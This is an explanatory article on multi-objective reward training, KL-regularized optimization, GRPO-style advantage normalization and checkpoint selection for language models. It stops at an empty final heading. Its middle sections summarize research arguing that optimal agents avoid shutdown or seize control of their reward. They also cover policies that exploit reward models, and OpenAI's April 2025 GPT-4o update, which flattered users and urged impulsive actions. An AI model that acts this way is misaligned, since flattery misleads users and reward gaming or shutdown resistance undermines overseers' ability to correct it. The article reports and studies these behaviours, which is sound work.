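# Multi-objective compromises and weight averaging in deployed language models

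## What does it mean to say that a trained model optimizes an objective?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, to raise or lower some measured quantity. For the models that companies release, developers train on many scores at once, choose among saved versions by running evaluations, average the weights of several versions, and merge separately trained models into one. People often summarize this process by saying that the model optimizes its objective, which leaves out much of what developers do. Whether a single objective still describes the result is partly a mathematical question and partly a behavioural one, and the answer depends on what "optimizes" means.

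### The training stages and some terms

Language models are usually trained in three stages, which *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) lists as generative pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the network assigns high probability to the actual next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it in the same way on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses.

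In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own responses, so it needs no examples to copy. A person or a program scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

At this stage researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reward signal is any score used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the score can come from a second neural network or from ordinary code, such as a script that checks the answer to a sum. The second network, called the reward model, learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Those choices are noisy. In two well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

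A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Suppose checkpoint A scores 80 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness, B scores 70 on both, and C scores 65 on both. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B therefore dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, because each scores higher on one objective. The Pareto front is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates, and the scores alone do not determine how to rank the models on it.

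### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Expected reward alone is a poor objective for a language model. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, or on the few that tie for best. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code that found degenerate output of this kind, with lower fluency and less variety. Reward models also make mistakes, which a policy trained to score well may learn to exploit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty.

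The usual remedy is to maximize

J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the initial model for this stage, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. E[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. In practice, the training code computes the difference in log-probability at every token and applies a penalty of β times that difference, while the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response.

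This objective has an exact optimum:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π⋆ into J. The objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π⋆). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π equals π⋆. Maximizing J is therefore the same task as matching a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues read that target as a Bayesian posterior, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence, and they conclude that reward maximization is the wrong picture of what this kind of training does.

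An example with two responses shows how much the initial model π₀ affects the optimum at different values of β. Suppose π₀ gives A and B probability 0.5 each, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. At β = 1, the optimum weights A by e ≈ 2.718 and B by 1, so A has probability 0.731. At β = 0.1, the weight on A is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, and A has probability 0.99995.

| Policy | Probability of A | KL from π₀ | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
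|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| Optimum for β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.931 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.931 |

At β = 1, the policy that always gives the better answer scores lower than the initial model. The optimal policy gives the worse answer 27% of the time, so this rate is not a failure of training. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still gives the worse answer about once in 22,000 responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the initial model gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimal policy is unique and also gives every response a nonzero probability.

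The optimum depends on the starting point π₀ as well as on β. If π₀ had given A only 1%, with the same rewards, the optimum would give A 2.7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. Rewards and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Some developers drop the penalty by setting β to zero, which leaves reward alone as the objective. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several papers that report better performance with this setting. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it allows catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis of planning tasks, may explain the mixed findings. It concludes that the penalty preserves variety and helps generalization when the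 initial model is already capable, can hinder learning when that model is weak, and somewhat reduces training accuracy. Setting β to zero removes π₀ from the objective, but π₀ still affects the result because training starts there and runs for a finite number of steps.

Real algorithms do not reach π⋆ either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF, as an approximate optimizer of this objective. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent π⋆ at all.

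These shortfalls are separate from any fault in the optimum itself. Suppose the aim is to reproduce the variety of human answers, and people split evenly between A and B. Two responses drawn from the optimum at β = 1 match with probability 0.607, compared with 0.5 for two human answers. More data and longer training will not remove that excess. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) writes the total gap as a sum of two parts, one due to imperfect fitting and the other to the objective's own optimum. The sum holds by definition, and the paper does not measure the size of either part in practice.

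### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that a model optimizes some quantity X may mean any of these:

- Training raised X. The model scores higher on X than it did before.
- The model maximizes X. No policy in some stated class scores higher.
- The model pursues X. It represents X internally and chooses its outputs in order to bring X about.

The claim that a trained model maximizes an objective has no content unless we specify the class of distributions being compared, because any distribution maximizes every objective over a class that contains only itself. The class might be all probability distributions, those that a given network can represent, or those that training can reach within a given budget, and the maximizer can differ from one class to another.

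Training can raise X without maximizing it. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 1, stopping training when the probability of A reaches 0.6 raises J from 0.500 to 0.580, below its maximum of 0.620. Maier, Maier and David (2025) observe in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers often stop training early on purpose.

A system can maximize an objective without pursuing it. A printer could be attached to a biased coin that lands heads 73.1% of the time, printing A on heads and B on tails. Up to rounding in the bias, this device is the maximizer of J at β = 1, but nothing inside it represents reward or divergence. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same point with a bottle cap, which a designer optimized to keep water in but which does not search for ways to do so. They call a system an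 optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and ranks them by an objective that it explicitly represents. They call this internal objective the mesa-objective and distinguish it from the behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense (whether some reward always fits a model is a question for later).

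A system can also pursue an objective that its training did not optimize. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as a loose analogy. Selection favoured genetic fitness, but it produced brains that plan for their own goals, and some people deliberately have no children.

Their maze example is closer to machine learning. An agent gets reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training improves the agent's performance on both. Only a test in a new maze, with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, shows which of the two the agent pursues, if either. The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* states that current reinforcement learning methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function.

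### Predicting a system from the limit of optimization

Much theoretical work on advanced AI studies perfect optimizers and applies the results to trained systems.

1. Developers train the system on an objective J.
2. Training raises J, and more data, more computation and better algorithms raise it further, towards the maximum.
3. The final system is therefore nearly the optimum of J.
4. The optimum of J has some property, such as a tendency to avoid being shut down.
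5. Systems that are nearly the optimum share that property.
6. So the final system will have it.

Most of the mathematics supports the fourth step. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study Markov decision processes, formal models in which an agent moves between states and collects reward. They prove that certain symmetries in the environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep a range of options open, and that many environments in which the agent can be shut down have these symmetries. They treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leave learned policies to future work. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) also start from an idealized agent. The agent can never learn from its observations whether people wanted the state of the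 world that a reward was meant to indicate or merely the sending of the reward, and this gives it an incentive to take control of the reward itself. The University of Oxford's public summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, extends the conclusion to any "sufficiently advanced" reinforcement learning agent, subject to two assumptions.

Some of the field's vocabulary has the same limit. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what humans want. Another essay, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, concludes that if the optimum is aligned and the trained policy is not, then the policy is not the optimum, so imperfect optimization explains every such failure. The deduction is valid, but it gives little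 help in predicting how any actual model will behave, because training is always imperfect.

Maier and colleagues dispute the third step. They call the belief that training yields a model which satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and they split the shortfall into three errors. Approximation error arises because the network cannot represent the best function, estimation error because the data are a finite sample, and optimization error because the algorithm stops short of the best weights available. Since none of these errors can be negative, the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. This rules out exact optimality but not near-optimality. In their view, missing the optimum does not make a model safe, because strong optimization can turn a small gap between the objective and what people wanted into a large failure.

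The fifth step is weaker than it looks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that behaves optimally on all but one prompt in a million has an average reward within a millionth of the best possible, whatever it does on the remaining prompt.

Some of the same researchers have tried to do without the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, grant that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward. They show that a weaker condition, retargetability, suffices for power-seeking tendencies. A system is retargetable, roughly, if changing a parameter such as the reward function can redirect its choices. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, still assume that the agent learns a goal, though not necessarily the intended one, that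 is consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove under simplifying assumptions that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

The first and third steps together assume that there is one objective and that the final model is nearly its optimum. Multi-objective training and weight averaging cast doubt on this assumption. A model trained on many scores may not have a single objective, unless something like a weighted sum combines the scores into a single J. A model with averaged weights may not be near the optimum, because its weights come from arithmetic on finished models, and no algorithm optimizes any objective during that arithmetic. Even the three errors of Maier and colleagues measure distance from the best value of one fixed objective. With several objectives there are several such distances, and once a model is on the Pareto front, reducing one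 of them must increase another.

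## How are several reward signals combined into one training signal?

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm needs a single number for each response. Developers who want correct, safe, readable and short answers have to turn several scores into that number, a step called scalarization. They can combine the scores with a formula, use different scores for different prompts, or train on one score after another. The algorithm then rescales the result before it updates the network's parameters, which can change the balance the developers chose between the scores.

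### The scores in a recent training run

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 120 billion parameters, lists 21 training environments and 37 datasets. An environment supplies prompts and scores the responses. In many of them, the score comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the response is right. For software engineering, the model edits a code repository and earns a reward only if the result passes the tests. For complicated instructions, the score follows a rubric that the developers fixed in advance. Of the two safety environments, one trains the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other trains it to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training. A separate language model, trained on human preference data, judges responses according to written principles. To teach the model a low-effort mode, the reward on 1–2% of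 the prompts depends on the number of tokens as well as correctness.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a shorter list of rewards. An accuracy reward checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs code against test cases. A format reward checks that the reasoning is between the required tags. For general requests, DeepSeek used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs.

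### Sums, products and constraints

The commonest formula is a weighted sum,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much gain on one score offsets a loss on the other. With weights of 2 and 1, a one-point gain on the first score offsets a two-point loss on the second. *DeepSeek-R1* adds its accuracy and format rewards with equal weights. If all the weights are positive and the KL penalty is ignored, a policy that maximizes the average weighted sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher average.

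Developers can also fit the weights to data. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI did this in its rule-based rewards, an earlier safety method. A language model graded each response against a set of rules. OpenAI used a small set of prompts with known good and bad responses to fit a linear model that turned the grades into one score. It then combined this score with that of a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

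Several reward models may score the same quality, each with its own errors. Averaging their scores is a weighted sum, but it requires running every model on every response. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the parameters of several reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, so only one model has to be run. On summarization, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The method makes the scoring of one quality more reliable, but it doesn't determine how much of that quality to trade for another.

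OpenAI chose a product for the safety training of GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to comply with a request or refuse it according to the user's apparent intent, which worked badly for requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement. One reward model gives the response a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is

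r = h·s.

The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. The table uses invented scores for four responses to a dangerous request to compare the product with a plain average.

| Response | h | s | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details left out | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
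| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Making an unsafe answer more helpful always raises its reward under the average, but has no effect under the product when s is zero. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy, but the formula doesn't impose a strict limit, since the partly unsafe answer in the second row earns more than the bare refusal.

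The average product also depends on whether the two scores are high on the same responses. Suppose half of model A's responses score 1 on both helpfulness and safety, and the other half score 0 on both. Half of model B's responses score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and the other half score the reverse. Both models average 0.5 on each score, but the average product is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The two averages are enough to compute the average weighted sum but not the average product, so a chart of average helpfulness against average safety can show two models at the same point when they score far apart on a product objective.

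To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared their responses to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with its older model o3 on prompts about biological risks. Of the responses that OpenAI's grader marked unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's could cause moderate or high harm, against 42.7% of o3's, but those two models differ in many other ways. Even in the controlled pair, the supervised examples changed along with the reward, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but does not show that multiplying works better than adding.

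An older approach, Safe RLHF, treats safety as a cost with a limit. In the standard form of such a problem, developers maximize the average reward R while keeping the average cost C at or below some limit d. The algorithm maximizes R − λC, raising the multiplier λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it, though never below zero, when the cost is below d. At any moment the objective is a weighted sum, but the developers choose only the limit, and the weight depends on that limit, the prompts and the current state of the model. Because the limit applies to an average, a model can satisfy it and still give a few very harmful responses if the rest are mild enough.

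### Separate prompts and successive stages

Developers can also avoid weighing two scores on the same response. The formula for the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward. But a maths problem gets the reasoning reward, while a general request gets either the helpfulness or the safety reward, depending on which dataset it comes from.

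With this arrangement, the share of each kind of prompt in the data acts as a weight, because one network answers all the prompts and an update for one kind changes the answers to others. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, training in a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training in all 21 environments together gave stable gains. If the policy could be any distribution, the shares would make no difference, because each prompt would have its own optimal distribution of responses however often it appeared.

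Both companies also train in stages. After the joint stage, NVIDIA ran a stage on software engineering alone, mainly because those responses take much longer to generate. It finished with a stage on the preference judge. DeepSeek's second stage had 1,700 steps and used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Longer training on those rewards risked reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Some developers instead train separate specialists and distil them into one model, as a later section describes.

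The formula for the exact optimum, from the previous section, gives a surprising result for stages. Suppose the first stage uses reward r₁ and penalty strength β₁, and reaches its optimum. The second starts from the resulting policy, uses r₂ and β₂, and penalizes distance from that starting policy. Its optimum is proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂).

A single stage on the weighted sum of the two rewards, with weights 1/β₁ and 1/β₂ and a penalty strength of 1, would have the same optimum as the two stages in either order. In practice, the order matters because training stops well short of these optima and a later stage can undo part of an earlier one.

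Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. By the same calculation, if each block of 400 steps reached its optimum, n blocks would be equivalent to one block with the penalty strength β divided by n. The whole run therefore holds the model to its starting point less strongly than the stated β of 0.001 suggests.

### From rewards to advantages

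DeepSeek and NVIDIA both use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which goes through these steps for each prompt:

1. The current policy generates a group of responses, 16 in both companies' main runs.
2. Each response gets its rewards, and the algorithm adds them into one total.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean total from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
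4. An update makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Larger advantages push harder, up to a cap on the change in one update.

A response therefore gains only by scoring better than the others in its group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards before the third step loses information. For example, two responses might be scored on two tests, each worth 0 or 1. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response instead passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, so the better response gets no more credit for passing two tests than for passing one.

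Their alternative, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. In the first case, the test that only one response passed contributes +0.71 to that response and −0.71 to the other, and the test that both failed contributes nothing. In the second case, each test contributes −0.71 and +0.71, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps those in the second case twice as large as those in the first.

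Normalizing each reward separately does not recover every distinction. Liu and colleagues also give an example with three responses that each have a total reward of 1: two pass only the first test, and the third passes only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the paper presents GDPO as doing better. GDPO does compute non-zero advantages for each test, but those for the second test are exactly the negatives of those for the first, so with equal weights they cancel and all three responses again get zero.

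The first experiments taught small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Liu and colleagues trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and 76.3% and 80.7% of responses were in the correct format. For the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO. Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would also separate the two cases worked above. When the team tried this on the smaller model, its average accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below GRPO's, and 0% of its responses were in the correct format.

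The maths experiments combined a reward for correct answers with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for all three models tested and left fewer responses over the limit. However, all three models had been more accurate before this training. The smallest scored 29.8% at the start, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, while the share of its responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. The comparison was more mixed on the other four maths benchmarks, where GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead for the two larger models.

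### Stated weights and effective weights

Whichever method developers use, a reward's effective weight in training differs from its stated weight. In GRPO, a reward's influence on the advantages is proportional to w·σ, where w is its stated weight and σ is its standard deviation within a group of responses. If every response in the group gets the same format score, σ is zero and the format reward has no influence on that group's advantages, however large its stated weight.

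Suppose a correctness score has a standard deviation of 0.4, a style score has one of 0.04, and both have a stated weight of 1. Under GRPO, a point of style counts as much as a point of correctness, as the weights specify, but correctness has ten times the influence because its scores vary ten times as much. Under GDPO, the two scores have equal influence, but a difference of 0.1 in style counts as much as a difference of 1 in correctness. Neither method can match the stated weights in both respects unless the standard deviations are equal. Adding a new reward also reduces the old rewards' share of influence. OpenAI suspected that its April 2025 update of GPT-4o had weakened an older reward signal.

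Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured this imbalance in a run that used no correct answers. One reward was higher when more of the sampled responses agreed on the final answer, and the other was higher when the model was more confident in its tokens. The two rewards had very different numerical scales. When the researchers added them before normalizing, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and benchmark accuracy fell. Normalizing each reward separately removed the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated at around step 240 until they added a further penalty.

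Weights can also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Staying within a length limit, for example, is much easier than solving a problem. Liu and colleagues kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of the length reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting it to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. In a run on a smaller model, the length score was nearly perfect after about 100 steps, while correctness had dropped.

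Changing the form of the reward had more effect than changing its weight. In a second version, a response received the length reward only if its answer was correct.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
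| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward and GDPO, the model became more accurate than at the start, and most of its answers stayed short. Lowering the conditional reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of long responses, as one would expect.

*SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) describes a weakness in normalizing each reward separately. Once a model has nearly mastered an objective, its scores on that objective hardly vary, and the remaining variation is mostly noise. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes this noise as large as the signal from an objective the model is still learning. In one of the paper's examples, fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of up to 1.41 and reverse the order of the two best responses. According to the paper, plain GRPO can also fail when the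 noise in the reward for a nearly mastered objective is as large as the first small gains on another.

SAW changes the weights at every step. It makes each reward's weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean. If correctness has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its coefficient is about 0.05. If format has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its coefficient is 2, and format receives about 97% of the weight. As the model learns the format, weight shifts to the other rewards. Developers can still multiply these weights by fixed priorities, but the run has no fixed weighted sum as its objective.

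On a later version of the tool-calling benchmark, SAW's reported gains in overall accuracy were only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the method it was added to. These figures average four evaluation runs, so they give little indication of how much results would vary if training were repeated. The same experiments also weaken the case for GDPO, which scored higher than GRPO on the smaller model (33.8% to 32.6%) but lower on the larger one (35.6% to 36.3%).

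### A language rule that costs accuracy

Developers sometimes accept lower accuracy to get a behaviour they want. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with accuracy and format rewards alone, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read.

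DeepSeek simply added this reward for reasoning in the question's language to the others. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then on a Chinese question, a correct answer reasoned entirely in English earns the same total as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in Chinese. How often the two rewards conflict depends on how much better the model reasons in English than in Chinese.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on Ukrainian maths problems. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from about 83% to 0.3%. Attempts in English succeeded more often, so they received positive advantages and became more frequent. Adding a language-consistency reward prevented nearly all of the shift to English but reduced accuracy modestly.

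Accuracy fell less where the model was already unlikely to switch languages. In the same paper, a Qwen model trained on easy Korean maths problems reasoned mostly in Korean even without the extra reward. Adding the reward raised the share of Korean words on a general knowledge test from 71.6% to 75.2%, while accuracy went from 31.5% to 31.0%, a difference too small to mean much. Adding harder problems to the training data instead raised accuracy on that test to 33.4% but lowered the share of Korean to 23.4%.

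*Think Natively* (2025) reports that a multilingual reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was more accurate when trained without a language-consistency reward, but it answered every question in English.

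## How do evaluations decide which model is released?

Developers score models on evaluations, such as a maths benchmark or a count of how often a model refuses harmless requests. The training algorithm never receives these scores, but developers use them to decide which data to train on, which runs to continue and which checkpoint to release. Any evaluation that affects these choices therefore acts as a further objective, in addition to the rewards used in training.

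### Choosing data and checkpoints

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two successors to its Nemotron 3 models, describes choices of this kind at several stages. NVIDIA wanted to improve its 120-billion-parameter model in Indian languages. After comparing mixtures on a smaller model, it devoted 10% of a 100-billion-token training stage to those languages, because larger shares brought diminishing gains. Later training on software engineering damaged the model's handling of very long texts, leaving it with a score of 33.5 on RULER-1M, a test of that ability. NVIDIA then added a short recovery stage, which raised the score to 81.0.

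NVIDIA's last choices concerned quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits so that the model is cheaper to run. It reduced the weights from 16 bits each to an average of about 4.8, then briefly trained the compressed model to match the original's token probabilities. It made three versions that allocated the bits differently and tested each after 200, 300 and 400 steps of this training, which gave nine candidates. Two of the versions did better after 300 steps than after 200. The third did best after 200, and NVIDIA released that checkpoint, discarding the later ones because of their evaluation scores.

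### How far one choice can shift the result

Suppose a developer has n candidate models and releases the one with the highest score. We can measure the effect of this choice by comparing it with releasing a candidate at random. Let p be the distribution over released models when the choice is random, and q the distribution when the highest score wins. A model can win only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of being a candidate picked at random. So q(x) ≤ n·p(x) for every model x, and

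KL(q‖p) = average of log₂(q(x)/p(x)) over x drawn from q ≤ log₂ n.

This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, but measured in bits and calculated over models instead of responses. For 20 candidates, it is at most 4.3 bits. If the candidates are independent runs of one recipe and no scores tie, the exact value for n candidates is log₂ n − ((n − 1)/n)·log₂ e, which is 2.95 bits for 20.

A few bits can matter if the evaluation favours a rare fault. Suppose 1% of runs produce a model that flatters its users, and these models always outscore the rest. A developer who picks the best of 20 will then release a flattering model 18% of the time. But the developer can only choose from the models that the runs produced. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 is on average only 1.87 points better than a random candidate.

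Evaluation scores are also noisy. In an earlier round of NVIDIA's tests, one compressed version kept a median of 99.18% of the original's scores after 200 steps, 98.36% after 400 and 99.16% after 600. The fall and recovery suggest that chance explains part of the difference. When the noise is as large as the real differences, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is luck. NVIDIA tested its finalists again on a broader set of benchmarks, which helps because the noise in the new scores did not affect the first choice.

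### Repeated tuning on the same benchmarks

Developers usually choose a model over several rounds. If they hold ten rounds with 20 candidates each, and start every round from the last winner, they test 200 models in total. Each round can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 20, so the limit for all ten is 43 bits, the same as for picking the best of ten trillion candidates at once. Testing all 200 models in a single round would have a limit of only 7.6 bits. When developers use the same benchmarks in every round, the model may improve more on those benchmarks than in the abilities they are supposed to measure.

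Even these figures hold only if developers use evaluations just to choose among models. Developers can also read the failed answers and write training data to correct them, or add a training stage, as NVIDIA did for long texts. They then get more information from an evaluation than a ranking, and the log₂ n limit no longer applies.

Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data, where they do affect the gradient. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples (about 0.09%) from the data for its later training stages because they matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks it checked. A language model made the final judgement on each match. When NVIDIA tested this model on altered copies of questions from two benchmarks, the model recognized 87.5% of the copies from one and 79.1% from the other, so some leaked questions probably remain in the training data.

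### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also choose the wrong model when no evaluation measures its fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

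OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For these updates, it often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

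Each change had looked beneficial alone, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of a user also made the effects worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the contributions of the changes, but testing them separately could miss the problem. For example, if three changes each raise sycophancy by 2 points on some scale, and testers notice only increases above 5, each change would pass alone even though the combined increase of 6 would be noticeable.

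The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

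The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If users tend to rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that uses those ratings. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

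OpenAI weighed the good numbers against the testers' doubts and chose to launch the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

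OpenAI then committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. Before that, it had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try a model before launch.

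### Thresholds and scores

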